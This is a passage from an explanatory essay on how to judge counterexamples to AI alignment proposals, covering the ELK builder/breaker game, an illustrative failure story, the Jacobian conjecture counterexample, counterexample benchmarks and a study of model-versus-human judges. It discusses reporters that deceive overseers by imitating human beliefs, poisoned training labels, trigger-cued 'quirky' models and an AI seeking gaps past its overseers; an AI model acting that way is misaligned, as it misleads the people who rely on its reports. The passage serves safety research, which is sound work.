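Adding a set of facts H that connect the atoms to familiar objects leaves the first term unchanged, because the atoms already determine the predictions. The second term becomes log P(M) + log P(H | M), which can't be higher than before. If people thought the connecting facts had one chance in a thousand of being right, adding them would lower the total by about ten bits. The search therefore drops them, and people end up with an ontology mismatch.

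When Christiano looked more closely, he found the story was inconsistent. The simulation has to include the computer that runs it, because the AI reads its data from there. No computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. It would need to store the state of all its own atoms and still have capacity left to compute what they do next, and it would have to simulate that computation too.

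The failure story could be repaired. Since an atom-by-atom simulation is impossible, the AI must reason about some parts of the world in a rougher, higher-level way. Its concepts could still be lower-level than ours or, more realistically, simpler than an atom-level description but alien to us. The argument about the score still applies, because it only requires a model that predicts the data without using human concepts. Christiano decided that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation, although he allowed that more detail might reveal other contradictions.

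The contradiction was in the atoms, and the failure didn't depend on them. When a builder finds an inconsistency, the next step is to remove the inconsistent detail and see whether the bad outcome still follows. A judge who only rejected the original story would have missed a real problem with the proposal.

### How plausible does a story have to be?

Most disputed stories are possible but unlikely. In a comment on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him go back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. The Alignment Research Center applies the same rule to its counterexamples to other researchers' approaches. It claims only that the counterexamples are possible, and expects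 the builder to show that they aren't.

To give a counterexample, the breaker has to say what situation the AI will meet, which habit training produced, and why that habit causes harm in that situation. The builder can then check each of these claims. Without these details, a breaker could say of any method that the AI will meet a situation nobody considered, that its learned habits will fail there, and that something terrible will follow.

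Another commenter proposed five standards for deciding when an alignment method is good enough.

| Standard | What satisfies the researcher |
|---|---|
| Naive | A story about how the method works |
| Typical-case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, no plausible failure comes to mind |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind |
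| Security mindset | In addition, a written argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter described Christiano's standard as worst-case and pointed out that its meaning depends on the word "plausible". The standard becomes ordinary paranoia if almost anything counts as plausible, and the typical-case standard if very little does. Christiano answered that he didn't see much difference between worst-case and ordinary paranoia, and that nobody needs to draw the line firmly. He thought it was fine for the most plausible failure anyone can find to become less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously completely implausible. He treated the security mindset as a later stopping point, which people reach when they have failed to find a failure story for a while and start trying to argue that there can't be one.

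His answer makes sense for a researcher deciding what to work on next, but it makes valid counterexamples hard to count, because the same story can pass one standard and fail another. For example, the story about the device that cuts an AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code is a legitimate objection under the worst-case standard but irrelevant under the typical-case standard, since nobody expects it to happen. A verdict of "valid" or "invalid" therefore means little unless the judge also names the standard.

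One reader's review of *My research methodology* praised it for making clear which parts are technical and which are judgment calls. The reviewer's examples of judgment calls were what counts as a plausible failure story and when an algorithm is doomed enough to abandon.

A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* made a stronger objection, that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. For an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond, the usual counterexample is that it will learn to pursue the reward signal. The commenter conjectured that an AI fresh from its initial training wouldn't have a detailed model of its own training process, so the first rewards might instead teach it to pursue whatever fits its concept of a diamond. Researchers could test when this happens, but a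 breaker's argument tempts them to discard the whole approach.

The reply was that the builder can make this argument as a move in the game, although players may be biased towards treating counterexamples as decisive. That is a fair answer if the game is about what is likely. It doesn't help under the ELK rules, where a builder who shows that a failure is improbable still loses, so the objection is to the worst-case standard itself.

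*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a probabilistic version of the game. The builder argues that the method will probably work and states the assumptions that make the bad cases unlikely. The breaker then checks whether a counterexample makes any of those assumptions less probable than the builder needs. An improbable story can still matter if it suggests many others like it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. This is very unlikely, but there may be a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%.

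Christiano accepts strange stories unless they contradict a clear assumption about reality that an alignment method might rely on. When they do, he tries to state the assumption and explain why it is acceptable for the method to fail in such an unrealistic story. For example, he is willing to assume that people with aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's strategies and so gain about as much influence over the future as it could, and to reject stories that violate this. He also rules out stories that only work because the model is too weak to use language or roughly understand what people want, since alignment methods needn't handle such a model.

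### Five ways to be invalid

The three ELK conditions cover only the reporter's answer, so a breaker can satisfy all of them with a reporter that training would never produce. Together with the rules about detail and plausibility, the conditions suggest five questions to ask about any counterexample.

1. Does the story attack the proposal as stated? The breaker may fill in details that the builder left open, but may not change the ones the builder specified. If the proposal covers a family of methods, defeating its weakest member leaves the others standing.

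2. Is the test case consistent? It mustn't contradict itself or known facts about physics and computation, as the atom-by-atom simulation did.

3. Would training select the bad behaviour? The bad reporter has to do at least as well as the honest one on everything that training measures, including any penalties.

4. Is the outcome clearly bad? The model has to understand the question and give an unambiguously wrong answer, and it has to know better. A border case, such as the diamond replaced atom by atom, doesn't qualify.

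5. Are the assumptions about cost right? The breaker often claims that honest translation is expensive or that the bad reporter is cheap, and either claim can be wrong.

The third question needs some care, because a breaker can always describe a bad reporter that fits the training data. Christiano and colleagues mention one that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". It would match every label collected before that year, but they ignore it because they expect ordinary regularisation to get rid of it. The breaker has to give some reason why training might favour the bad reporter, or at least not disfavour it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes a related point. If a misaligned AI is searching for a way past its overseers, even one gap is too many. Gradient descent isn't searching for a harmful model, so the risk depends on how common harmful models are among those it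 might find. Many stories confuse the two cases and show only that a bad model exists, which would be enough only if training were searching for one.

The proposal also has to be competitive, and ideally Christiano and colleagues want the extra resources it needs to grow more slowly than those the AI itself needs. Claims that these extra resources grow without limit need checking. To show why honest translation might become very complicated, they imagine a reporter that has to report how many people are in a room. The predictor might represent the room as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each further layer makes the translation longer. They concede that this example isn't very realistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They rely on other kinds of mismatch to take the argument further.

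### A fluent story that fails

The following counterexample is invalid and constructed for illustration. It attacks the proposal to penalise reporters for reading variables that the predictor calculates late.

> The predictor simulates every atom in the building, including the computers in the basement that run it. To answer "Is the diamond in the room?", the direct translator has to read thousands of variables from all over the vault, and its penalty grows with each one. The human simulator reads only the finished footage, which is a single variable, and computes exactly what a person watching it would conclude. Its penalty is much smaller, so training selects it. Later, a robber takes a few seconds to steal the diamond and leave a perfect fake in its place. The predictor forecasts normal footage because it has modelled the fake, and the reporter reports to the owner that the diamond is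 safe.

The story fails the first question. The proposal penalizes all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation, rather than the number of variables. The finished footage is one variable, but the predictor has to finish its whole calculation to produce it. Some contest entrants proposed a penalty on the number of variables, and the story is closer to an objection to their proposals.

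The test case is also inconsistent, because the simulation includes the computers that run it. This error is harmless because the breaker can let the predictor use a coarser model that leaves out the basement, without changing anything else in the story.

With the penalty corrected, training no longer selects the human simulator. Suppose that in a training episode the predictor's full calculation takes 1,000 units of computation, and the first 600 determine where the diamond ends up. The direct translator needs those 600 units and perhaps 30 of its own, so its penalty is 630. The human simulator needs all 1,000 and perhaps 10 of its own, so its penalty is 1,010. Both agree with the human labels, so training selects the direct translator for its lower penalty.

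The story passes the fourth question. A quick swap is a central example of theft, the question is simple, and the predictor forecasts the footage correctly because it has modelled the fake. Someone who checked only the three ELK conditions would accept the counterexample.

Asking the fifth question reveals another harmless mistake. A reporter can't feasibly work out exactly what a person should conclude, but one that reasons as well as it can would work just as well for the breaker.

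The story's only fatal error is that it misreads the penalty. This is easy to miss because the story correctly concludes that the penalty fails. The case of the robber who rigs the camera in advance shows why. If the predictor can tell after 400 units what people will believe, a reporter that stops there gets a smaller penalty than the direct translator's 630. A judge who remembers that result might accept the invented story because its conclusion is right. The breaker could repair the story by having the reporter stop early, but it would then be the published counterexample.

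## When can a counterexample be checked by computation or experiment?

The invented counterexample failed because it was based on a misreading of the penalty, which a judge could notice only by comparing the story with the proposal. Counterexamples to mathematical claims are sometimes easier to check, because they can contain everything needed to confirm them. In July 2026 a mathematician working with a language model published one that settled a question open since 1939.

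### Three points with one image

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers, such as the coordinates (x, y, z) of a point, and produce another list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone locally, because two points close enough together never land in the same place. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere.

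With one variable the conjecture is easy to prove. The determinant is then just the derivative, and a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is a straight line such as 2x + 3, which anyone can invert. The counterexample has three variables and three outputs:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map has to send at least two points to the same point and have a constant nonzero determinant. Checking the first requirement takes a few lines of arithmetic at three points.

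| Point (x, y, z) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

All three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three.

The determinant takes longer, but a substitution from Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, makes it manageable by hand. Let u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Wherever x isn't zero, the map becomes

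f₁ = A/x², f₂ = B/x, f₃ = γx,

where A = u + u² − γu³ and B = 2 + 4u − 3γu². By the chain rule, the determinant is the product of two simpler ones. Changing variables from (x, y, z) to (x, u, γ) contributes −x³. Going from (x, u, γ) to the three outputs contributes the sum of the following three terms, divided by x³ (the subscripts mark partial derivatives).

- γ(A_u B_γ − A_γ B_u) = 3γ²u⁴ − 2γu³ − 3γu²
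- A_u B = 9γ²u⁴ − 18γu³ − 9γu² + 8u² + 8u + 2
- −2A B_u = −12γ²u⁴ + 20γu³ + 12γu² − 8u² − 8u

The x³ factors cancel, so the determinant is (2/x³) × (−x³) = −2. It is a polynomial, so it also equals −2 where x is zero.

A reader who doubts the algebra can test the determinant numerically. The three outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most 14. If it weren't constantly −2, a point with coordinates picked at random from a million integers would give −2 with probability at most 14 in a million.

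### Checked overnight, explained later

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced the map on 19 July 2026. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that his announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Nobody has published a full account of who did what. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) mentions only that the prompt included encouragement, similar to the "keep going" messages that a staff member sent Claude during a different problem. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that it wasn't a one-line prompt.

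This uncertainty did not affect whether people accepted the result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that by the time he woke up the next morning somebody had already checked the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos and colleagues verified it separately in Isabelle, another proof checker.

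Understanding the counterexample took longer than checking it. Mathew said that one could check the map was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao gave such an explanation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He also explained why a blind search would have been unlikely to succeed. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 360, and these may have to satisfy as many as 1,329 equations to make the map's determinant constant.

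In September, van den Essen (2026) showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that a person could have found the map with elementary algebra. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and said it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. His derivation starts with the polynomial x + x²y + x³z as one of the three outputs, makes the simplest available choice at each step, and ends with Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables.

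Mathematicians could therefore accept the counterexample before they understood it. The only evidence for a failure story about an alignment proposal is its explanation, so a judge who doesn't understand the story has no reason to believe it.

### Five models that rejected a correct counterexample

The map is easy to check, so it is a clean test of whether language models can judge a counterexample. Shortly after the announcement, a blogger asked 14 models without web access about it, giving each one the formula, the claimed determinant and the three points. Seven confirmed the counterexample, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five rejected it, including GLM 5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, arguing that the determinant wasn't constant. Another model ran out of space before it answered, and Claude Opus 4.8 assumed the counterexample was already known and asked for more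 information.

Each model received one query at default settings, so the counts are not enough to rank the models. The results show that a model can write out a wrong calculation and reject a valid counterexample because of it, even when the prompt contains the full formula.

A model can also give a wrong answer from memory. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that the problem was still open, presumably because its training data ended before July. In mathematics, a few lines of code can correct both bad reasoning and outdated recall. A model judging failure stories could make the same two mistakes, and there would be no code to catch them.

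### Breaking programs

The most precise measurements of how well language models find counterexamples come from programming, where a computer can check every attempt. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from faulty programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model receives a problem and a faulty solution, and has to produce an input on which the solution gives the wrong answer.

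One example is the task of choosing the most valuable load for a bag that holds 9 kg. The faulty program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. Suppose one item weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three others each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. The program takes the $8 item, which leaves no room for any other, whereas the three smaller items fit exactly and are worth $9 together.

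Sinha and colleagues define a counterexample in a way that carries over to other fields. A claim states that a proposition P is true for every input that meets conditions H, and a counterexample is an input that meets H but makes P false. In REFUTE, H is the contest's rules for valid inputs, which a script checks. P is the proposition that the program solves the problem, which the benchmark tests by comparing the program's output with that of a known correct solution.

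The dataset was meant to include only cases that require some thought. Of the 647 initial problems, 152 were removed because they were hard to grade automatically, 92 because they were too easy, and 58 because the faulty program failed on randomly generated inputs. Another 21 were removed because their programs had faults planted on purpose, as bait for contestants who earn points by breaking other people's code. The selection favored programs that had passed all the official tests until another contestant found an input that broke them. The remaining 324 programs had passed a median of 17 tests before failing.

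| Model | Problems it could solve (estimated) | Counterexamples found, prompt only | Shown the correct program | Allowed to run code (best setup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

Going by their contest ratings, the best models could solve nearly half the problems, yet they found a failing input for fewer than one faulty program in ten. Showing them the correct program barely helped. The low success rate is partly due to filtering, which removed the faults that are easy to expose. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

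Later work uses the results of automatic checks to improve models as well as to score them. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to write counterexamples that a proof checker can confirm. The main obstacles were too few examples and too few successes during training, which left the models little to learn from. The researchers generated extra examples by altering existing statements and rewarded the model for more than one kind of achievement. They report a large improvement over other models on three benchmarks of their own. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that reads a particular program and searches for inputs that break it, instead of generating general tests for the problem the program is meant to solve.

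This kind of training needs a checker that is inexpensive to run and hard to fool. If a language model judged failure stories and supplied the reward, training would favour stories that persuade the judge, whether or not they were valid. The same problem arises in ELK, where the judge is the human who watches the footage.

Every program in REFUTE is also guaranteed to have a fault, but a breaker attacking an alignment proposal has no such guarantee. A similar benchmark, UOJ-Bench, has 1,525 faulty programs and no correct ones in its code-breaking sets. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) points out that a model could get every verdict right on these sets by calling every program faulty, without finding any counterexamples. It therefore adds a set of 900 programs that includes correct ones. A fair test of a breaker in alignment would likewise need some proposals that work, but nobody has a supply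 of them.

### A theorem about shared concepts

Some alignment theory is mathematical, and a computer can check counterexamples to it. A 2025 example concerns natural latents, an idea that John Wentworth and David Lorell developed. A natural latent is roughly a variable that captures what several parts of a system have in common. If different minds tended to settle on the same latents, an AI and a human would share some concepts, which would make ontology mismatch less severe.

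Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* stated a theorem about information that two observations share. Suppose that once you know either of the observations X₁ and X₂, learning the other tells you at most ε bits more about a variable Λ. Now replace Λ with a new variable Γ, drawn at random from the probabilities that X₂ alone gives for Λ. The theorem said that once you know either observation, learning the other tells you at most a fixed multiple of ε bits more about Γ.

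Other researchers showed later that year that this was false. The following counterexample, constructed for illustration, can be checked with a calculator. Let s be a very small probability. With probability s, X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1. With probability s, both are 1. Otherwise, both are 0. Let Λ equal X₁.

Once you know X₁, you know Λ, so X₂ adds nothing. X₂ alone determines Λ except when X₂ is 1, which happens with probability 2s. In that case Λ is a fair coin flip, so learning X₁ adds one bit. The error ε is therefore 2s.

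The new variable Γ is 0 when X₂ is 0 and a fair coin flip when X₂ is 1. If we know only that X₁ is 0, Γ is almost always 0, so a 1 is very surprising. Learning X₂ removes most of that surprise. The information it adds, which is the new error, is about s × (½ log₂(1/s) + 0.22) bits, or (¼ log₂(1/s) + 0.11) times the old error ε. The new error is 2.6 times the old one when s is 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand), 5.1 times at 2⁻²⁰, and 10.1 times at 2⁻⁴⁰. This ratio grows without limit as s shrinks, so no fixed multiple of ε can bound the new error.

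Lorell published a repaired theorem that measures the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The repair is natural because the square root of this divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so two probability distributions that are each close to a third must be close to each other. A rare surprise also can't make the error arbitrarily large. The original measure has neither property.

This is how the builder and breaker game should go when the proposal is a formal statement. The refutation didn't depend on anyone's judgment of what was plausible, and it showed which part of the claim needed to change. But it didn't show that natural latents are a bad idea, because the replacement theorem supports much the same hope.

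### What the formal statement leaves out

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions a person wrote, but a person still has to confirm that those definitions mean what they should. After calculating a determinant in Isabelle, Ramos and colleagues therefore proved that the entries in their formal matrix are the partial derivatives of the map. Otherwise, they might have verified a fact about the wrong matrix. They also checked some small changes to the conjecture. Rescaling one output makes the determinant exactly 1 without making the map invertible, and adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

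Even people who work on counterexamples can easily make mistakes in formal statements. The acknowledgments of *Learning to Disprove* thank Terry Ding for pointing out an error in how the researchers had formulated the counterexample target.

In alignment, the gap between the formal statement and the proposal people care about is much wider. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is an example. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges a small part of the argument. The paper gives protocols in which an honest debater can win with modest computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses far more. Researchers then formalised one of these protocols in Lean.

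The mathematics represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives each answer with some fixed probability. For protocols that use such an oracle, it also assumes that a small change in those probabilities changes the final result only a little. If a breaker claimed that the theorem was false, Lean would settle the matter. But if the breaker described a judge whose answers depend on how charmingly a debater phrases the question, the theorem would still hold, because it doesn't cover such a judge, while the plan to use debate on real people may fail. A counterexample can also disprove the formal statement but leave the underlying proposal mostly intact, as with the first theorem about resampling.

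The Jacobian conjecture had a fixed statement for 87 years, so nobody could answer the counterexample by saying they had meant something else. The builder of an alignment proposal can nearly always do so. Changing the statement is legitimate if the new one is as useful as the old one, but deciding whether it is takes the same kind of judgment that formalising was supposed to avoid.

### Training a reporter to see what it learns

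Some claims in a failure story can be tested by experiment rather than settled by proof or judgment alone. If the breaker claims that training could produce a bad reporter, someone can train a reporter and check whether it is bad. Algebra and experiment can both help evaluate a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, as a method called contrast-consistent search illustrates.

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It needs no human answers, so training can't reward a reporter for copying human mistakes. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's activations and assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

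(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that assigns probability 1 to the true statement and 0 to the false one has zero loss.

A breaker can defeat this with the "get what you train for" tactic. The breaker picks any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and describes a probe that answers yes with certainty if the property holds and no with certainty if it doesn't. The two probabilities still add up to 1 and the smaller one is still 0, so the loss is again zero, even though the property need not be related to the true answer.

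*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that a bad probe can score as well as a good one, then tests whether training picks bad probes in practice. The researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random and trained probes as usual. The probes often learned to detect which word was there instead of which answer was right.

An experiment that finds the bad reporter is strong evidence for the breaker, who only has to show that it could be learned, but failing to find it is weaker evidence for the builder. Suppose a builder trains 300 reporters and none is a human simulator. If the runs are independent, the builder can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs in that setup would produce one. That bound doesn't apply to a larger predictor, a different architecture or a sequence of actions that the experiment didn't include.

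A small experiment can also favour the honest reporter simply because of how it was built. A toy vault might have two yes-or-no facts, whether the diamond is present and whether a screen is up to hide a theft, and a camera that shows a diamond if either is true. Training never includes a screen, so a reporter that reports whether the diamond is present always agrees with one that reports whether the camera shows a diamond. They differ only when the diamond is gone and the screen is up. A few lines of code can confirm that both reporters have zero training loss and that the second is wrong in that case.

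If a builder then trained a network on this toy, the result would depend on the network's inputs. If one input directly encoded the diamond's presence, the network could easily learn to copy it, and the builder would see an honest reporter. ELK assumes that getting this information from the predictor will be difficult, because in the hard cases the predictor has no single variable for the diamond and translating its knowledge takes a lot of computation. A fair experiment would need a predictor whose knowledge is in a form people can't easily read, along with ground truth that the experimenters have and the training process doesn't.

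Mallen and colleagues ran a partial test of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so they knew the right answers and that the models could produce them in other contexts. Probes recovered most of the correct answers from the models' activations, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is encouraging for builders, but the researchers introduced the errors deliberately, with a known cue, so the experiment doesn't test whether ordinary training on human answers would produce a human simulator.

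### Ten scores and an argument

The automated researchers that Anthropic described in August 2026 got the kind of feedback these experiments provide: a score for each of the ten faults they worked on. A person could ignore an agent's explanation and look at the score, so the agents were closer to a model looking for a failing input in REFUTE than to a breaker attacking an ELK proposal.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that conceptual alignment research is harder to evaluate than empirical or formal work. An experiment can produce results its designer didn't expect, and a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. With conceptual work, such as deciding whether a threat is realistic or a plan has a hidden flaw, people rely mostly on their own judgment, and experts often disagree. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that AI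 systems could do this work, but he expects it to be harder to tell whether they have done it well.

A breaker can often calculate whether a bad reporter matches the training labels, but not whether a test case is realistic enough to matter. One practical response is to ask a model to attach a small program to each failure story, containing the honest reporter, the bad reporter, the loss and a case in which the reporters disagree. Running the programs would weed out stories whose bad reporter scores worse than the honest one, and would take a human reader very little time.

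A computational check wouldn't have caught the invented counterexample to the penalty on late variables. A breaker who thought the penalty counted variables would write a program that counted them, and the program would correctly calculate that the human simulator wins. Someone would still have to read the proposal and notice that it penalises computation instead.

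## How often are models' counterexamples valid?

Checking a model's counterexamples takes a person's time, so it matters how many are valid. Nobody seems to have measured this for alignment proposals. The closest measurement comes from philosophy, where the model produces counterexamples to a definition instead of a training method.

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad, and then wants it back. Philosophy students still do this as a game. In *The Counterexample Game*, the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald had language models play it. One copy of a model gives a counterexample to a definition, another copy repairs the definition, and the next counterexample is to the repaired version.

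### Attack and repair

Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for a friend. The attacking model had to describe a concrete, realistic case that the definition would misclassify. The repairing model then had to revise the definition, but it could not switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions.

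In 120 chains, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds. In another 120 chains of 50 rounds each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. Opus 4.5 also judged all 1,200 counterexamples from its own chains and 1,800 from the mixed ones. It accepted a counterexample if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow, and rejected it if the definition already gave the right answer or the case was confused or unrealistic.

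Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had written, using the same rules and without knowing which round each came from. On average, they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same set.

Some counterexamples were easy to judge. When the definition was "A game is an activity done for fun", the attacking model described a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying playing at all. Poker is still a game, and all five people and Opus accepted the counterexample. Another definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and the attack described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. Everyone rejected this counterexample, because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

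A later counterexample to a definition of "game" was children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people thought this wasn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausibly was. Opus accepted the counterexample and said that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call make-believe a game.

The attacks got worse as the chains went on. In the Opus chains, the judge accepted 69% of the first attacks, 42–50% of the second and third, and only 17–30% from the sixth onwards. In the mixed chains, it accepted 48% at the start and 9% in the last round. Averaged over whole chains, it accepted 36% of Opus's attacks and 21% of the mixed chains'. Drucker and Mahowald treat these rates as upper bounds, because Opus accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did. If that ratio held for the later rounds, people would accept a bit under a fifth of the attacks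 in the Opus chains.

The judge's ratings of the definitions in the mixed chains don't support the idea that validity fell because the definitions had run out of flaws. Accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 on a five-point scale. Many of the longer definitions had become lists of special cases.

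The rules of the experiment probably contributed to this. The repairing model had to revise the definition after every attack, including the invalid ones, so it often repaired problems that didn't exist. The ELK game avoids this by letting the builder argue, at step 5, that the breaker's scenario fails. A builder who patched a proposal after every failure story a model produced would probably end up with a much longer proposal that was no safer.

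Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help. The judge accepted 35% of Opus's attacks when Opus could see the history and 36% when it saw only the current definition. The definitions also kept returning to earlier content. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain.

The rate of valid counterexamples also varied widely with the concept being defined. By its own judgment, Opus found valid counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" 55% of the time, but to definitions of "mistake" only 12% of the time. These differences were fairly consistent across separate chains, so they seem to come from the concepts. A validity rate measured on one alignment proposal may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

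### What the judge is worth as a filter

If a model judge could discard the invalid counterexamples, a low validity rate wouldn't matter much. The 60 items and five raters give 300 pairs of one person's verdict and Opus's verdict on the same counterexample. People accepted the counterexample in 96 pairs (32%), and Opus accepted it in 180 (60%). Drucker and Mahowald report that only the person accepted it in 12 pairs. It follows that both accepted it in 84 pairs, only Opus accepted it in 96, and neither accepted it in 108.

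| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Opus accepted 84 of the 96 counterexamples that people judged valid (87.5%), but it also accepted 47% of those that people rejected. Keeping only the counterexamples Opus accepts therefore raises the share that people judge valid from 32% to 47% (84 of 180), but discards one in eight of the valid ones.

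This is much less useful when valid stories are rare. Take the earlier example of 200 failure stories, four of them valid. A judge with these error rates would keep three or four of the valid stories and about 92 of the 196 invalid ones. At fifteen minutes a story, the reader's work falls from fifty hours to about twenty-four, but only about one in 27 of the remaining stories is valid. For half of them to be valid, the judge would have to accept fewer than 2% of the invalid stories. (The error rates might well differ for failure stories, so this is only a rough guide.)

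Running Opus several times and taking a vote would remove its random errors, but not a consistent tendency to accept cases like the make-believe one. Its errors look consistent, since 96 went in one direction and 12 in the other.

### How far the experts agreed

These calculations treat each person's verdict as correct, but the five raters often disagreed. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the items. Two people who each accepted 32% of items at random would agree on about 56%, so researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of raters.

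Raters disagreed about one counterexample to the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. In it, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters agreed that this is an accusation the definition doesn't cover. One thought the definition covered it. The fifth thought the definition was ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying that the thing they did was wrong.

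Opus agreed with individual raters about as often as they agreed with each other (64% of the time on average, against 68%). It matched the raters' majority vote on 68% of the items, with a kappa of 0.42. Since Opus accepted 36 of the 60 items, these two figures imply that the majority accepted 17, and that Opus accepted all 17 plus 19 others.

Opus accepted every counterexample that most of the experts accepted, and its only mistakes were accepting some that most of them rejected. A majority of the experts accepted 28% of the counterexamples, but with only 60 of them, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 41%.

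When explaining its verdicts, Opus nearly always quoted clauses of the definition and suggested refinements, and it sometimes appealed to outside authorities. The human raters tended to give a short intuitive verdict such as "classic!" or "seems totally fine", and they hedged more. Someone who judged the explanations by their thoroughness would prefer Opus's, including the ones that defend a bad counterexample.

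### Critics that find fault on request

The attacking models had to produce a counterexample every round, whether or not a good one was available. In earlier work, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. Their critic also had to give a criticism every time, even of a perfect summary. Separate scores estimated whether the summary had any flaws and whether the criticism was good.

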